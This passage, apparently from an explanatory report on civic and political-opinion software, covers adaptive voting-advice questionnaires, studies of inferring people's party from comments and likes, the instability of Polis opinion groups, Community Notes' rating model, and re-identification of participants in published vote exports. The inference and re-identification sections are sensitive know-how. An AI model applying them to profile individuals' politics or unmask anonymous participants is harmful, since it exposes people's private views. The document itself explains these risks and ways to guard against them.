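The researchers then let software choose the questions. After each answer, it updates the person's position on a two-dimensional map. For each remaining question, it estimates how likely a "yes" and a "no" are, and how uncertain its predictions for all the other questions would be in either case. It then asks the question that should leave the least uncertainty. Someone whose first answers strongly suggest opposition to the EU would probably not get another question about the EU until late in the questionnaire.

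This adaptive questionnaire matched the short form's accuracy after nine questions. After 31, it reached 74 percent, or about 24 of the 32 names. Some of the improvement came from predicting people's answers to the remaining questions before matching them with candidates. That step alone raised the short form's accuracy from 40 to 47 percent. In another test, the software could also choose whom to ask. After 1,400 answers, about five per person, it correctly predicted 80 percent of the remaining answers. The short form needed 8,990 answers to reach the same accuracy.

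A position on the map is much less useful without the answers behind it. The researchers report that an earlier method, which recommended whoever was closest on the map, found only 16 percent of the right candidates even when people had answered every question. A two-dimensional map can show which part of the political field someone belongs to, but many candidates in that part differ on particular issues.

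In the same study, the researchers hid some of the candidates' answers and tried to predict them. Predictions from the average answer to each question were right 66 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for predictions from a candidate's position using the model of Clinton, Jackman and Rivers. The choice of model made less difference than the choice of questions. Principal component analysis, the technique behind the Polis map, was right 75 to 77 percent of the time, depending on how the researchers turned positions back into answers.

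All the test subjects were candidates, whose views may be more consistent than those of voters because politicians know their party's programme and have to defend it in public. In their 2025 study, Bachmann and colleagues note that voters are spread more evenly over the political map, because their answers are less consistent with one another. Nine questions would therefore probably reveal less about a voter than about a candidate.

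*IRT for voting advice applications* (Sigfrid, 2024) describes a similar method that lets users stop whenever they like. Each question belongs to a single scale, such as economic left to right, which makes the result easier to interpret. When people answered only a few questions, this method identified the best match more often than asking the same number of questions in a fixed order.

An adaptive questionnaire needs data in advance on how the answers are related. Smartvote can use the candidates' answers, but a new consultation has no such data. The 2025 study tried to fill this gap by having GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, answer as a member of each of eight Swiss party groups, 50 times per group. A questionnaire that started with these invented answers made significantly fewer errors than one that started from random values. Like other predictions by language models, this method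 would probably work less well for a local dispute.

### How certain an early recommendation is

Three quarters of Smartvote users stop before the end of the questionnaire. They receive a list of candidates but aren't told how much it would change if they kept answering. In a 2026 study, Bachmann and colleagues tried to estimate this change and tested their estimates on the answers of 1,122 real voters in the canton of Zurich.

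The software samples up to 1,000 plausible positions for a voter, based on the answers so far. For each position, it predicts the missing answers and finds the 36 best-matching candidates. If most of these lists resemble the current one, further answers will probably change little. The software's estimate of the overlap between the current and final lists was off by 6.3 percentage points on average. An ordinary progress bar, which rises by the same amount with each question, was off by 10.2 points.

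The software can also pick out individual candidates who are likely to stay on the list, by finding names that appear both in the current recommendations and in those based on predicted answers. Half of these names were in the final list after 15 questions, and three quarters were after 35.

The estimates are less accurate for people who hold unusual combinations of views or give mostly neutral answers. They are also less accurate when many similar candidates are close to the voter's views. The names on the list can then keep changing, but this may matter little to the voter, since any of these candidates would represent them about equally well.

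In an experiment, 130 people from the canton used versions of the questionnaire that displayed this certainty in different ways. Those who saw an honest estimate answered 63 questions on average, while those who saw an exaggerated one answered 49. People who saw a preview of likely candidates answered the most, averaging 68, compared with 56 for those who saw no display. After exclusions, each group had only about 20 members. Participants rated the displays about equally accurate, even when the certainty was exaggerated, so a platform that overstates its certainty could shorten people's visits without their noticing.

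These studies treat the final list as the correct one, although the researchers acknowledge that nobody knows what a good recommendation is. Even a complete questionnaire contains only some of the questions it could have included. Sigfrid cites a 2009 simulation by Stefaan Walgrave and colleagues that repeatedly drew 36 statements from a pool of 50. The share of users for whom a given party came first varied greatly between draws.

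### What people write

People also reveal their politics in comments, including comments about other subjects. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, tested whether language models without special training can tell Republicans from Democrats by their posts on two American websites. On Debate.org, where users argued for or against a motion, 3,511 self-declared Republicans and Democrats had posted 22,265 arguments. Reddit users don't declare a party, so the researchers sampled 1,000 users from each of the partisan forums r/Conservative and r/democrats and labelled them by forum, leaving out anyone whose comments other members had voted down on average. They then collected up to 100 recent comments from each user, excluding any in those two forums.

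GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, predicted the author's party from each text and rated their confidence in each prediction from 1 to 5. A text was either one user's side of a debate or all of a user's comments in one Reddit forum.

The researchers measured accuracy by F1, averaged across the two parties. For Republicans, F1 combines the share of users the model labels Republican who really are with the share of all Republicans it identifies. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect guessing 1. When both parties have equal numbers, as they nearly did here, F1 is usually close to the share of correct guesses.

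From a single text, GPT-4o scored 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit, and Llama scored 0.619 and 0.534. These scores are better than chance, but not by much. Combining several texts by the same user helped a lot. The best method used only the texts on which the model was most confident, and chose the party it had guessed most often among them. These are GPT-4o's scores:

| | One non-political text | A user's non-political texts combined | A user's political texts combined |
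|---|---|---|---|
| Debate.org | 0.619 | 0.685 | 0.750 |
| Reddit | 0.606 | 0.799 | 0.829 |

GPT-4o's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. Its score rose from around 0.5, no better than chance, where it was least confident to above 0.8 where it was most confident. This is little help to someone classifying an entire forum, who has to include the doubtful cases, but someone who only wants a list of likely Republicans can leave them out.

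Some of the texts classed as "non-political" dealt with political subjects. The category covers everything outside the sites' politics sections, including debates about religion, which revealed a user's party almost as well as debates about politics did (0.742 against 0.750 on Debate.org). Science and health scored just under 0.7, while sport, music, fashion and films were less revealing. Because words such as "abortion" and "tax" appeared under health and economics, the researchers repeated the test after removing texts that a classifier identified as political, and they report that accuracy remained strong. Some of the clues were cultural. GPT-4o tended to be confident when a text about cars mentioned Tesla or a text about music mentioned Taylor Swift. It was also confident about texts containing words that both parties use equally often, such as "minimum wage", so it must have taken account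 of how people used them.

These users were committed partisans who had either chosen to declare a party on Debate.org or taken part in partisan Reddit forums without being voted down. A town forum would include many people who support neither side or rarely think about politics, and the models had no option for classifying them. The 0.80 score is therefore probably too high for the general public. On the other hand, both models date from 2024, and much stronger ones now exist.

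Later tests of language models have used different material, so they don't show directly how much newer models have improved. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, tested six systems, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in scripted conversations. The scripted users expressed views on a subject such as abortion or climate change and later asked the system to place them on a political scale from 0 to 10. All six systems put the users in the right order, and each step along the scripted range of views moved the placement by 0.5 to 2.5 points. This shows that current assistants readily infer an ideology from a few opinions. But the scripted users had no other opinions, so the experiment could not test whether the inference would be right for a real person who opposes abortion and wants higher taxes.

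Political positions are hard to infer from short texts. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) examined how a language model internally represents 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress, and notes that many of them carry no partisan signal. Most people probably write things that give no hint of their party even more often than politicians do. For tweets by German politicians, *Ideology Prediction of German Political Texts* (2026) reports that accuracy rose to 86 percent when at least 100 words were available. Few comments on a civic platform are that long, and a Polis statement is limited to 140 characters.

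### What people like

Software could infer political opinions from online behaviour long before language models were good enough to read comments. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) used Facebook likes to predict personal traits, including whether someone was a Democrat or a Republican. It reported that, given a randomly chosen Democrat and a randomly chosen Republican, its model could tell which was which 85 percent of the time. This is easier than labelling each person separately, because the model can compare two people and there is always one from each party.

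Denmark provided a harder test because nine parties had seats in its parliament. *Parsimonious data* (Kristensen, Albrechtsen and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 3,050 people about their voting intentions and asked them to share their Facebook identity. For 659 of them, the data included both a preferred party among the nine and at least one like for a post by a party or politician. The paper compared predictions from these likes with predictions from survey answers on social background, political values and current issues.

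| Information used | Correct party out of nine | Correct side, left or right |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | 35.8% | 80.3% |
| Latest political like | 43.9% | 81.3% |
| All political likes in two years | 60.9% | 90.1% |
| All political likes, for people with at least seven | 70.8% | 96% |

Random guessing would pick the right party 11 percent of the time. A single like for a politician's post was at least as informative as 19 survey variables, and adding the survey to the full record of likes barely improved the predictions. The most predictable people were the 153 who had liked at least seven posts and given at least 80 percent of their likes to one party. Guessing that party was right for 91 percent of them.

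These likes are close to open declarations of support, so it is less surprising that they predict a person's politics accurately than it would be if musical taste did. The results also apply only to people who like political posts, who are probably more politically active than others. The dataset still included public likes from about 1.3 million Danes, 23 percent of the population, and about a million of them had liked at least seven political posts.

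The survey results are more relevant to civic platforms. The same answers identified the correct political side four times out of five, but the correct party only about one time in three. A platform that asks about values and current issues can therefore learn roughly where people stand from answers that don't reliably predict how they will vote.

### A crowd and a person

A method that classifies 80 percent of people correctly may still be wrong about most of the people it flags, if few people hold the view it is meant to detect. Suppose 50 of a council's 1,000 residents would abolish all parking charges, and the council uses software to identify them. The software is right 80 percent of the time, both for people who hold the view and for people who don't. It flags 40 of the 50 who hold the view, but also 190 of the 950 who don't, so only about 17 percent of the 230 people flagged hold it.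 Software that flagged nobody would classify 95 percent of residents correctly but find none of the 50.

The rarer a political view is, the less a study's score reveals about an individual who appears to hold it. The published studies avoid this problem because they mostly compare large groups. Lee and colleagues had almost equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, so a score of 0.80 meant that about four in five labels were correct.

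More evidence makes the list more reliable. If the council ran a second test with the same accuracy but independent errors, a list of the people flagged by both tests would contain 32 who hold the view and 38 who don't, raising the share of correct labels from 17 to 46 percent. The gain would be smaller in practice because two tests based on the same person's answers or comments tend to make the same mistakes.

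Although most names on the council's list are wrong, the council can still use it to estimate how common the view is. If nobody held it, the software would flag 20 percent of residents by mistake, and if everybody did, it would flag 80 percent. It flagged 23 percent, which is one twentieth of the way from 20 to 80, so about 5 percent of residents hold the view. This works only if the council knows the software's error rates and they are the same in its town as where they were measured.

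Accurate totals do not show that software has predicted individuals' answers correctly. Language models that imitate survey respondents can get the average right but get individual answers and relationships between groups wrong, according to *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026). *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found that instructions which brought a model's answers closer to those of particular people could make the overall distribution of answers less realistic.

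A low average error can also be misleading, as Ahn and colleagues pointed out, because a model may achieve it by predicting nearly the same answer for everyone. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found this pattern when models estimated people's personalities from their writing. In many of the tests, the predictions stayed close to what is typical of the population or of the model itself, and only a few models and traits showed clear signs that a model had picked up something about the individual. The study did not cover politics, but the same check would be useful for political predictions.

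### What counts as the right answer

Accuracy also depends on what researchers count as the correct answer. For Debate.org it was the party a user had declared, for Reddit the forum where the user had been well received, and for Denmark the party a person intended to vote for. The Smartvote studies used the advice a person would have received after answering every question. These measures can disagree about the same person. In the traffic consultation, Ben might call himself a conservative, vote Green in local elections and want fewer cars in the centre. Software that labelled him a conservative would match his description of himself but misjudge his vote and his views on traffic.

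A declared party is a strong clue to someone's vote. *Learning from Convenience Samples* (2025) measured how much each piece of survey information helped a simple statistical model predict voting choices. When the researchers randomly shuffled people's party identification, accuracy fell by about 31 percentage points, roughly four times as much as when they shuffled age, the next most useful item. Because most respondents voted for the party they identified with, the researchers repeated their experiments without party identification. Accuracy measured with it is weak evidence of how well a model could infer people's politics from a platform that asks only about traffic.

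Views on particular policies are harder to predict from a political label. Among the Swiss candidates, knowing a person's political position improved predictions of their individual answers by only 11 percentage points over simply predicting the average answer.

People also change their answers, so some scores for digital twins are measured relative to people's own consistency. In *Synthetic Personalities*, twins built from a survey of 2,058 Americans scored about 0.72 before this adjustment and 0.88 after it, which implies that participants repeated their own answers about 82 percent of the time. A single prediction is still subject to the unadjusted error, which here was more than one answer in four.

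Results from the United States may not apply elsewhere. With two large parties, there are only two labels to choose between, and the Danish survey shows how much accuracy can fall when there are nine. Many of the clues are also specific to the country. A mention of Tesla or Taylor Swift may suggest a person's party in the United States but not in Denmark. Lee and colleagues used only English texts from American users and warn that the signs of partisanship may differ considerably in other political systems.

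Even within one country, errors differ by party. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* compared how well three recent models predicted Americans' answers to a question about vaccine safety. The average error for Democrats was about 0.6 points on the answer scale in all three models. For Republicans it was 0.86 with GPT-5.4-mini, 1.23 with Gemini 3 Flash and 1.62 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4-mini was even less accurate for independents than for Republicans, with an average error of 0.99. Party identification was the only characteristic associated with larger errors in all three models.

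Such differences also affect estimates about a crowd. The council could recover the true 5 percent from a list full of mistakes because its software was equally accurate for everyone. Suppose instead that the software wrongly flags 30 percent of residents on one side of politics and 10 percent on the other. In a town with equal numbers on each side, the error rate would average 20 percent. In a neighbourhood where three quarters of residents belong to the side with more errors, it would average 25 percent. If the council still assumed 20 percent there, it would report some support for a view even if nobody in the neighbourhood held it.

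## Whether the opinion groups exist outside the software

Software can place people accurately on a political scale even if they do not form groups. For example, the residents of a town might be spread evenly between those who would ban cars and those who would lift every restriction on driving. Polis would still sort them into at least two groups, so a report of two groups is not evidence that two groups exist.

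Four tests would provide better evidence. Real groups should have few people between them (separation). They should stay much the same when a few more people vote (stability). Another reasonable method should find roughly the same groups (recovery). Members should agree that the description of their group fairly represents their own views (recognition).

### How k-means divides an even crowd

Suppose there is one resident at each position from 1 to 10 on the car scale. Polis's clustering algorithm, k-means, has to find two groups, and its centres start at 2 and 9. It assigns residents 1 to 5 to the first centre and residents 6 to 10 to the second, moves the centres to 3 and 8, and stops because everyone is already assigned to the nearer centre. Residents 5 and 6 are in different groups although they are only one step apart, while resident 5 shares a group with resident 1, who is four steps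 away.

The average silhouette of this division, the score Polis uses to choose the number of groups, is 0.56. Three groups would score only 0.47, so Polis chooses two. If the residents had formed two real camps, with five people evenly spaced between 1 and 3 and five between 8 and 10, the score would be 0.86. The score therefore does reflect separation, but Polis uses it only to compare different numbers of groups. The score cannot be used to compare two groups with one, because the formula needs the distance to a neighbouring group and a single group has no neighbour.

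The order of voting can also change the groups, even when everyone's opinions stay the same. Suppose residents 1 and 2 vote first, so the centres start at their positions. Once the others have joined, the algorithm stops with residents 1 to 4 in one group and 5 to 10 in the other. The centres are then at 2.5 and 7.5, and resident 5 is exactly halfway between them, so the algorithm leaves resident 5 in the second group. If there were two real camps, the algorithm would find them from either starting point.

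### Group counts in 119 conversations

Gelauff examined how far this problem affects real consultations. Polis could form two to five groups in each of the 119 conversations, and 114 of the exported files included the number it chose. Gelauff clustered the final votes of 112 conversations from scratch, allowing the same range.

| Number of groups | Reported by Polis (114 conversations) | Recomputed from the final votes (112 conversations) |
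|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 (75%) | 70 (63%) |
| 3 | 20 (18%) | 15 (13%) |
| 4 | 6 (5%) | 15 (13%) |
| 5 | 3 (3%) | 12 (11%) |

Recomputing the number of groups gave the same result in 70 of the 112 conversations, more groups in 33 and fewer in nine. Gelauff does not consider the recomputed numbers more correct, and they may not be. But analysing the same votes in one go changed the number of groups in more than a third of conversations, so an organiser should not present that number as a firm finding.

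Even when the numbers agree, the groups may have different members. Gelauff tried to reproduce the published assignments from the exported files and could not recover them "in any meaningful way". The main reason is that Polis recalculates its map as votes arrive, and each calculation starts from the previous one's axes, group centres and number of groups. This helps keep the map steady while people are using it, but it makes the final groups depend on the whole history of the conversation, and the export preserves only the last state. Gelauff also found several bugs in the software. Different random starting points led to identical results in 97.8 percent of cases, so random chance does not explain the failure.

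The groups also leave out many people who took part. A quarter of participants cast six or fewer votes in their first session, below the threshold of seven, and only 8.5 percent returned for a second. Polis makes an exception for people who have voted on every available statement, so some of these brief visitors are grouped, but many are not. A report that 60 percent of participants belong to one group may therefore mean 60 percent of those who were grouped.

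Polis automatically records participants as agreeing with the statements they submit, so the calculation includes some votes that nobody cast. Gelauff's predictions suggest that some of these participants disagree with their own statements, and the automatic vote moves them closer to people with the opposite view. Only about 16 percent of participants wrote a statement, so the effect on most groups is probably small.

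### Other ways to summarise the same votes

Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, objects to every step of the Polis procedure. Filling in missing votes attributes views to people who never expressed them. Principal component analysis was not designed for votes that are either for or against. K-means minimises the sum of squared distances between people and their group's centre, so it may leave a few people far from the centre of the group that supposedly represents them. Researchers have developed "fair clustering" methods with other aims, such as guaranteeing that any large enough set of similar people has a centre nearby.

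Other methods estimate the number of groups from the data without Polis's upper limit of five. *Fast sampling and model selection for Bayesian mixture models* (2025) applied one such method to the answers of 1,566 people in a CBS/New York Times opinion poll and found eight groups, one with only five members. The estimated probability of there being eight groups was 0.74, but this assumes that people belong to distinct groups. If opinions vary continuously, a model of this kind may use several groups to approximate the spread, even though no separate groups exist.

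Parliaments offer a better check on whether software recovers real groups, because their members belong to parties that exist independently of it. *Graphical model-based clustering of categorical data* (2026) analysed 16 votes in the US Congress of 1984 and found subgroups within the parties. The two main Republican subgroups differed mostly over missiles and anti-satellite programmes. The division into parties and the division into subgroups can both be valid, since a Republican who opposed a missile programme belonged to the party and to a faction within it. The correct number of groups therefore depends on how much detail the analyst needs.

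An organiser can also summarise a consultation without forming any groups. Grossi describes methods that choose a short list of statements to represent all the participants. In one of them, each participant adds 1 point to a list's total for the first statement on it that they support, ½ for the second, ⅓ for the third and so on, and the best list is the one with the highest total. Suppose a town has 80 drivers and 20 cyclists, and each side supports only its own statements. Successive statements for drivers add 80, 40, about 27, 20 and 16 points, while the first statement for cyclists adds 20. The best list of five therefore has four statements for drivers and one for cyclists, in proportion to their numbers, even though the method doesn't sort participants into groups. A ranking by votes would choose five statements for drivers.

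Another method counts how many participants support at least one statement on the list. In this town, one statement for each side would satisfy everybody, so the other three places would not change the count. The organiser still has to decide whether fair representation means favouring large groups, as proportional lists do, or variety, as this method does. With either method, someone also has to fill in the blanks by estimating whether participants would support statements they never saw.

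### Whether the axis runs from left to right

Community Notes does not sort its raters into groups, but their positions on its axis make it possible to look for camps. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, fitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings by 1.07 million people. They measured separation with a bimodality coefficient, which in a large crowd is:

(skewness² + 1) / kurtosis

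The bimodality coefficient is calculated from a distribution's skewness (how lopsided it is) and kurtosis (how heavily extreme values weigh in it). It is 1 if everyone holds one of exactly two positions and about 0.555 if people are evenly spread, so a value above 0.555 suggests two camps. The coefficient was 0.597 among people with at least 50 ratings and 0.641 among those with at least 100, so active raters seem to form two camps, but with many people in between. The coefficient for all raters was only 0.378, mainly because the model pulls people with few ratings towards zero.

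Andreou and Sirivianos also tested how many axes the ratings support. They hid 2 percent of the ratings, predicted them and measured the typical error on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.377 without any axis and 0.309 with one. A second axis reduced it to 0.290, but a third made almost no further difference, at 0.289.

They then shuffled the ratings at random and fitted two axes again. Each axis still accounted for half of the variation the two captured, but together the axes did not improve predictions. Software always produces the requested number of axes, even from noise. Organisers could check a Polis map in the same way, by testing whether it predicts votes they have held back.

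The second axis on Community Notes may reflect trust in institutions, since notes about COVID and the war in Ukraine lie furthest along it. This is an interpretation, because nobody asked the raters about trust, and part of the axis may reflect region or language. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly divided people on the first axis, X published 71.5 percent of those nearest the middle of the second axis but only 11.7 percent of those furthest from it. Some of the unpublished notes may be less helpful, but a model with one axis cannot represent the support they get from people at one end of the second axis.

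Testing whether the first axis runs from left to right requires a measure of ideology that does not come from the ratings. *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025), an earlier version of the study already mentioned, estimates the politics of X accounts from the members of parliament they followed and a survey of experts on political parties. It compares these positions with the side of the axis on which notes about each account's posts fell. Given two American notes, one from each side, the positions of the accounts they were about correctly identified which side each note came from 82 percent of the time. In France, Britain, Brazil and Japan, where the comparison also covered hostility to elites, the figures were between 75 and 81 percent.

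Results from other countries show why such checks are necessary. *Affective and interactional polarization align across countries* (2023) derived an axis from who retweets whom. The axis matched left and right in every country studied except Germany, where it ran from the establishment to populists and put the Left party on the same side as the far-right AfD. In Poland, the party at the "left" end was the centre-right Civic Platform. A platform that automatically labelled the ends of such an axis "left" and "right" would have misdescribed many Germans.

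Researchers sometimes label individual raters as left, right or neutral. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a study of notes written by language models, classed people as left if their position on Community Notes was below −0.15, right if it was above 0.15 and neutral otherwise. This method is reasonable for comparing large groups of American raters. It is much less reliable for one person at 0.16, whom a few more ratings could move into the neutral group. Positions may also change with the platform. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) reports that estimated positions on Community Notes became less polarised after the system's rules changed.

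### Whether people's views form an ideology

Groups and axes are useful only if people's answers to different questions correlate. Since 1964, when Philip Converse published *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, political scientists have argued over how strongly they do. Converse found that the average correlation between answers on domestic issues was 0.53 among candidates for Congress but only 0.23 among American voters. When interviewers asked the same voters a typical question again two years later, about 13 in 20 took the same side, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Converse concluded that many people had no real opinion on such questions and answered more or less at random.

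Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that much of the inconsistency came from vague survey questions. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder supported this view in *The Strength of Issues* (2008), where opinions looked much more stable and more closely connected once they averaged people's answers to many questions on the same subject. This gives some reason to trust a map based on dozens of votes per person, but not the position of someone who has cast only seven.

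The later debate is about people in the middle. David Broockman argued in 2016 that many voters who look moderate hold a mix of strong views from opposite sides. Suppose two more people join the traffic consultation. Gita would close the centre to cars and build the bypass, but opposes both higher parking charges and a cut in petrol tax. Hugo takes the opposite side on all four questions. On the scale from favouring cars to restricting them, each has two answers worth +1 and two worth −1, so both score 0 even though they disagree on every question. A second axis might separate them, but a map of a hundred statements will always leave out some differences of this kind.

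In *Moderates* (2023), Anthony Fowler, Seth Hill and colleagues partly defended the single left-right scale. They estimated that it describes the views of most Americans fairly well, including many who really are in the middle. A substantial minority hold combinations of views that it does not describe. A platform would serve that minority better if it reported both each person's position and how well their answers fit it.

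How strongly opinions correlate also depends on the time and place. *SimPol* (2026), a simulation of political beliefs in European countries, cites research in which opinions line up along fewer dimensions as polarisation grows. Parties can have this effect too. Andreou and Sirivianos point out that legislators in a polarised parliament may vote along a single dimension even though they disagree about several issues. The same consultation questions could therefore produce sharper groups during an election campaign than a year later.

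### Where the neutral point lies

Even if everyone agreed on what an axis measures, they would still need to know which position on it is neutral. The model behind Community Notes tries to separate a note's quality from its political appeal. Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?*, proved that ratings alone cannot do this in a unique way. Their argument uses a simplified version of the model:

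rating = quality + (rater position × note position)

In one example, note A leans left (position −1) and has a quality of 0.8, while note B leans right (position 1) and has a quality of 0.6. Three people rate both notes.

| Rater's position | Rating of note A | Rating of note B |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (left) | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| 0 (neutral) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 (far right) | −1.2 | 2.6 |

Now move all three raters one step to the left, to −1.5, −1 and 1, and change the quality of note A to −0.2 and of note B to 1.6. Every rating stays the same. The last rater's rating of note B, for instance, was 0.6 + 2 × 1 = 2.6 and is now 1.6 + 1 × 1 = 2.6. But note B has become the better note. The same trick works for a shift of any size, which the paper calls γ:

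(quality + γ × note position) + (rater position − γ) × note position = the original rating

For any two notes with different leanings, some value of γ reverses their order. A more sophisticated algorithm could not determine which order is correct, because both versions fit the ratings perfectly.

In practice, the software produces one version because it penalises large values. Gamba and colleagues proved that, in their simplified model, this penalty puts the neutral point between true neutrality and the average rater's position. If a note's quality is unrelated to its leaning, the method is guaranteed to rank notes correctly only when the average rater is neutral. In the example, the average rater is at 0.5, and moving the neutral point just over 0.1 to the right is enough to rank the worse note higher.

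X penalises note terms more heavily than positions, which should keep the neutral point closer to where it should be, but this cannot remove the error entirely if the raters lean to one side. The proof leaves out missing ratings and the other filters X uses, so it does not show how many real notes X ranks wrongly.

A biased neutral point matters less for notes that both sides rate highly, because their positions are close to zero and shifting the neutral point hardly changes their estimated quality. For other notes, the platform can correct the bias with outside information, such as a set of notes that experts have already judged, but it then has to defend its choice of experts. Otherwise, it has to accept that the ranking partly reflects what pleases the average rater, which is easier to justify if the raters resemble the platform's users.

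Raters on Community Notes are volunteers, and Andreou and Sirivianos found that the most active tenth of them cast 61.5 percent of the ratings. Polis also depends on who takes part, because the centre of its map is the average of the people who voted. Someone near the centre is moderate compared with the other participants but might be far from moderate in the wider population.

### Whom the groups represent

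The largest conversation in Gelauff's collection is an extreme case. Aufstehen, a German left-wing movement, asked its early supporters what it should stand for, and more than a quarter of their responses arrived in the first 24 hours. Any opinion groups among these supporters were divisions within one part of the German left. The movement needed to know about those divisions, but they are weak evidence of how Germans as a whole were divided.

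Self-selection affects the size of groups as well as their views. If a cycling club sends its members the link to a traffic consultation, the group that wants to restrict cars will grow although nobody in town has changed their mind. A group may also be missing from the results because its members never heard of the consultation or did not care enough to take part. If politically active people have more consistent opinions, as Converse's comparison suggests, people who choose to take part will tend to form clearer camps than their neighbours would.

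Organisers can reduce this problem by recruiting a representative sample. The AI company Anthropic recruited about a thousand American adults, chosen to be representative, when it used Polis to collect views on the principles a language model should follow. Sampling this way makes the percentages more meaningful, but k-means would still divide even a perfect sample into groups if the population's opinions were evenly spread.

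### The reply that groups are only a summary

The Computational Democracy Project says its opinion groups offer a simplified representation of the votes, and does not claim to have discovered natural groups. It admits that k-means is "very limited in the kinds of patterns it can find", but keeps it because the results are relatively predictable and easy to interpret. On this view, opinion groups are like the income brackets in a government report, which help readers see how incomes are distributed even though no natural boundary separates people who earn £29,999 from people who earn £30,000.

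This reply works as long as the conclusions do not depend on where the boundaries fall, but with opinion groups they sometimes do. Suppose 90 residents are evenly spread along the car scale, and a statement is supported by 25 of the 30 who most want to restrict cars, 28 of the 30 in the middle and 11 of the 30 who most favour cars. If the software splits the residents into two equal groups, and the supporters in the middle divide equally between them, 87 percent of one group and 56 percent of the other support the statement. The organiser can announce that both sides agree. If the software makes three equal groups instead, only 37 percent of the most pro-car group support the statement, and the same votes show that one group objects.

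Income brackets also have published boundaries, so anyone can recalculate the figures. Gelauff could not do this with Polis groups. An organiser could address both problems by repeating the analysis with two, three, four and five groups after voting closes, and reporting agreement only where it appears in every version. Gelauff recommends that organisers do their own analysis at that stage and state what they want to learn from it.

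Venkat (2024), in *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*, ran a randomised trial to test whether the groups at least produce a good summary. Participants felt better represented by a social-choice summary than by the Polis summary. The social-choice method, which comes from the same field as Grossi's representative lists, aims to cover every perspective.

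A third method in the trial aimed to keep the statements within one perspective from contradicting each other. *Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions* (2024) describes a method of this kind. Participants approve arguments, and a moderator, the participants or language software records which arguments conflict. Voting rules then select sets of popular arguments that do not conflict.

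Venkat cautions that the social-choice method needs more theoretical work before organisers can use it. The trial comes closest to testing recognition, but its questions were about summaries, not membership. People can dislike the summary of a real group, or feel well represented by the summary of a group that the software drew arbitrarily. Still, the result weakens any defence of opinion groups that rests only on their usefulness.

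Organisers and journalists who lead their reports with the number of groups also tend to forget that the groups are a summary. The five groups in vTaiwan's 2024 consultation on AI averaged only about 21 members, and five is the most that Polis can report. A reader of such a report could easily conclude that Taiwan has five schools of thought on AI.

The 2015 consultation on Uber fits the defence better. Its two groups matched a dispute that was already well known, and officials received a list of statements on matters such as compulsory insurance and registration. They could discuss each statement on its merits, which did not depend on how the software grouped the participants.

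## Whether answers can be traced to the people who gave them

To form opinion groups, the software needs each participant's individual answers. Even if the file contains no names, someone may later work out whose answers they are, which is called re-identification. Answers can also be linked to named people without re-identification. A voting advice application may pass its results to an advertising company, a hacker may copy a party's list of users, or a published total may cover so few people that it reveals their answers.

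### Published votes

According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Export*, the standard Polis export includes each participant's row and opinion group. It also has a line for every vote, with the voter's number, the statement's number, the vote and the time. Another table contains the text of every statement and its author's number. These numbers have no meaning outside the conversation.

But someone who already knows a few of a participant's answers can look for the row that contains them. Suppose 300 residents take part in the traffic consultation, and a colleague has often heard Ben talk about traffic. If participants split evenly on each statement, and their answers to different statements are independent, each answer the colleague knows halves the number of rows that could be Ben's. Nine yes-or-no answers can form 512 combinations (2⁹), more than the 300 participants.

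| Answers the colleague knows | Possible combinations | Other participants likely to match | Chance that nobody else matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 | 2.3 | 10% |
| 9 | 512 | 0.6 | 56% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 0.07 | 93% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 0.01 | 99% |

If the colleague knows nine of Ben's answers, Ben's row is slightly more likely than not to be the only match. If it is, the colleague can read the rest of his answers. A typical Polis participant casts about 32 votes, so the colleague would learn about 23 more.

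The colleague would need to know more than nine answers, because real answers are correlated. Ben's opposition to the bypass adds little once the colleague knows that he wants to close the centre. Most Polis statements also draw more agreement than disagreement, and a popular answer rules out few people. If 90 percent of participants agree with each statement, someone who agrees with 50 of them would still match one or two of the other 299 participants on all 50. People with unusual opinions are the easiest to trace. Someone who rejects just three statements can probably be identified from those answers, since only one participant in a thousand would reject the same three.

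The colleague also has to know that Ben took part. In a town of 20,000 adults, about 40 would give the same nine answers. If all of them were equally likely to take part, a single matching row would have only about a one in 40 chance of being Ben's.

The vote times can remove that doubt. If Ben posts online that he has just voted, only one participant may have been active in the few minutes before his post. Author numbers make it even easier to find his votes. Anyone who recognises a statement as Ben's, because he used the same words at a public meeting, can look up its author's number and then every vote he cast.

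Statements about participants themselves are riskier than opinions, because outsiders often already know the answers. MyDem0cracy's *Privacy Policy*, written by a Toronto group that planned to publish all the votes and comments from its online conversation, warned participants about this. Its example was someone who answers that they live in the M6G postal area, identify as LGBTQ and study political science. If a tenth of 300 participants live there, a tenth are LGBTQ, a thirtieth study political science and these traits are unrelated, only about one conversation in ten would include anyone with all three. A person who has all three is therefore almost certainly the only one in the conversation, and their social media profile may well mention all of them.

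MyDem0cracy advised participants to pass on anything they would rather not share. This relies on participants' judgement, and they may not realise how much a few answers reveal in combination. Organisers can protect them better by rejecting statements about age, address or identity before anyone votes on them. Rejecting them later is not enough, because the Polis export still lists rejected statements, and MyDem0cracy planned to publish them too.

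An organiser could also delete the times and author numbers from the published file, but some research depends on them. Gelauff needed the author numbers to find participants who seemed to disagree with their own statements, and the voting times to find out how few people returned for a second session.

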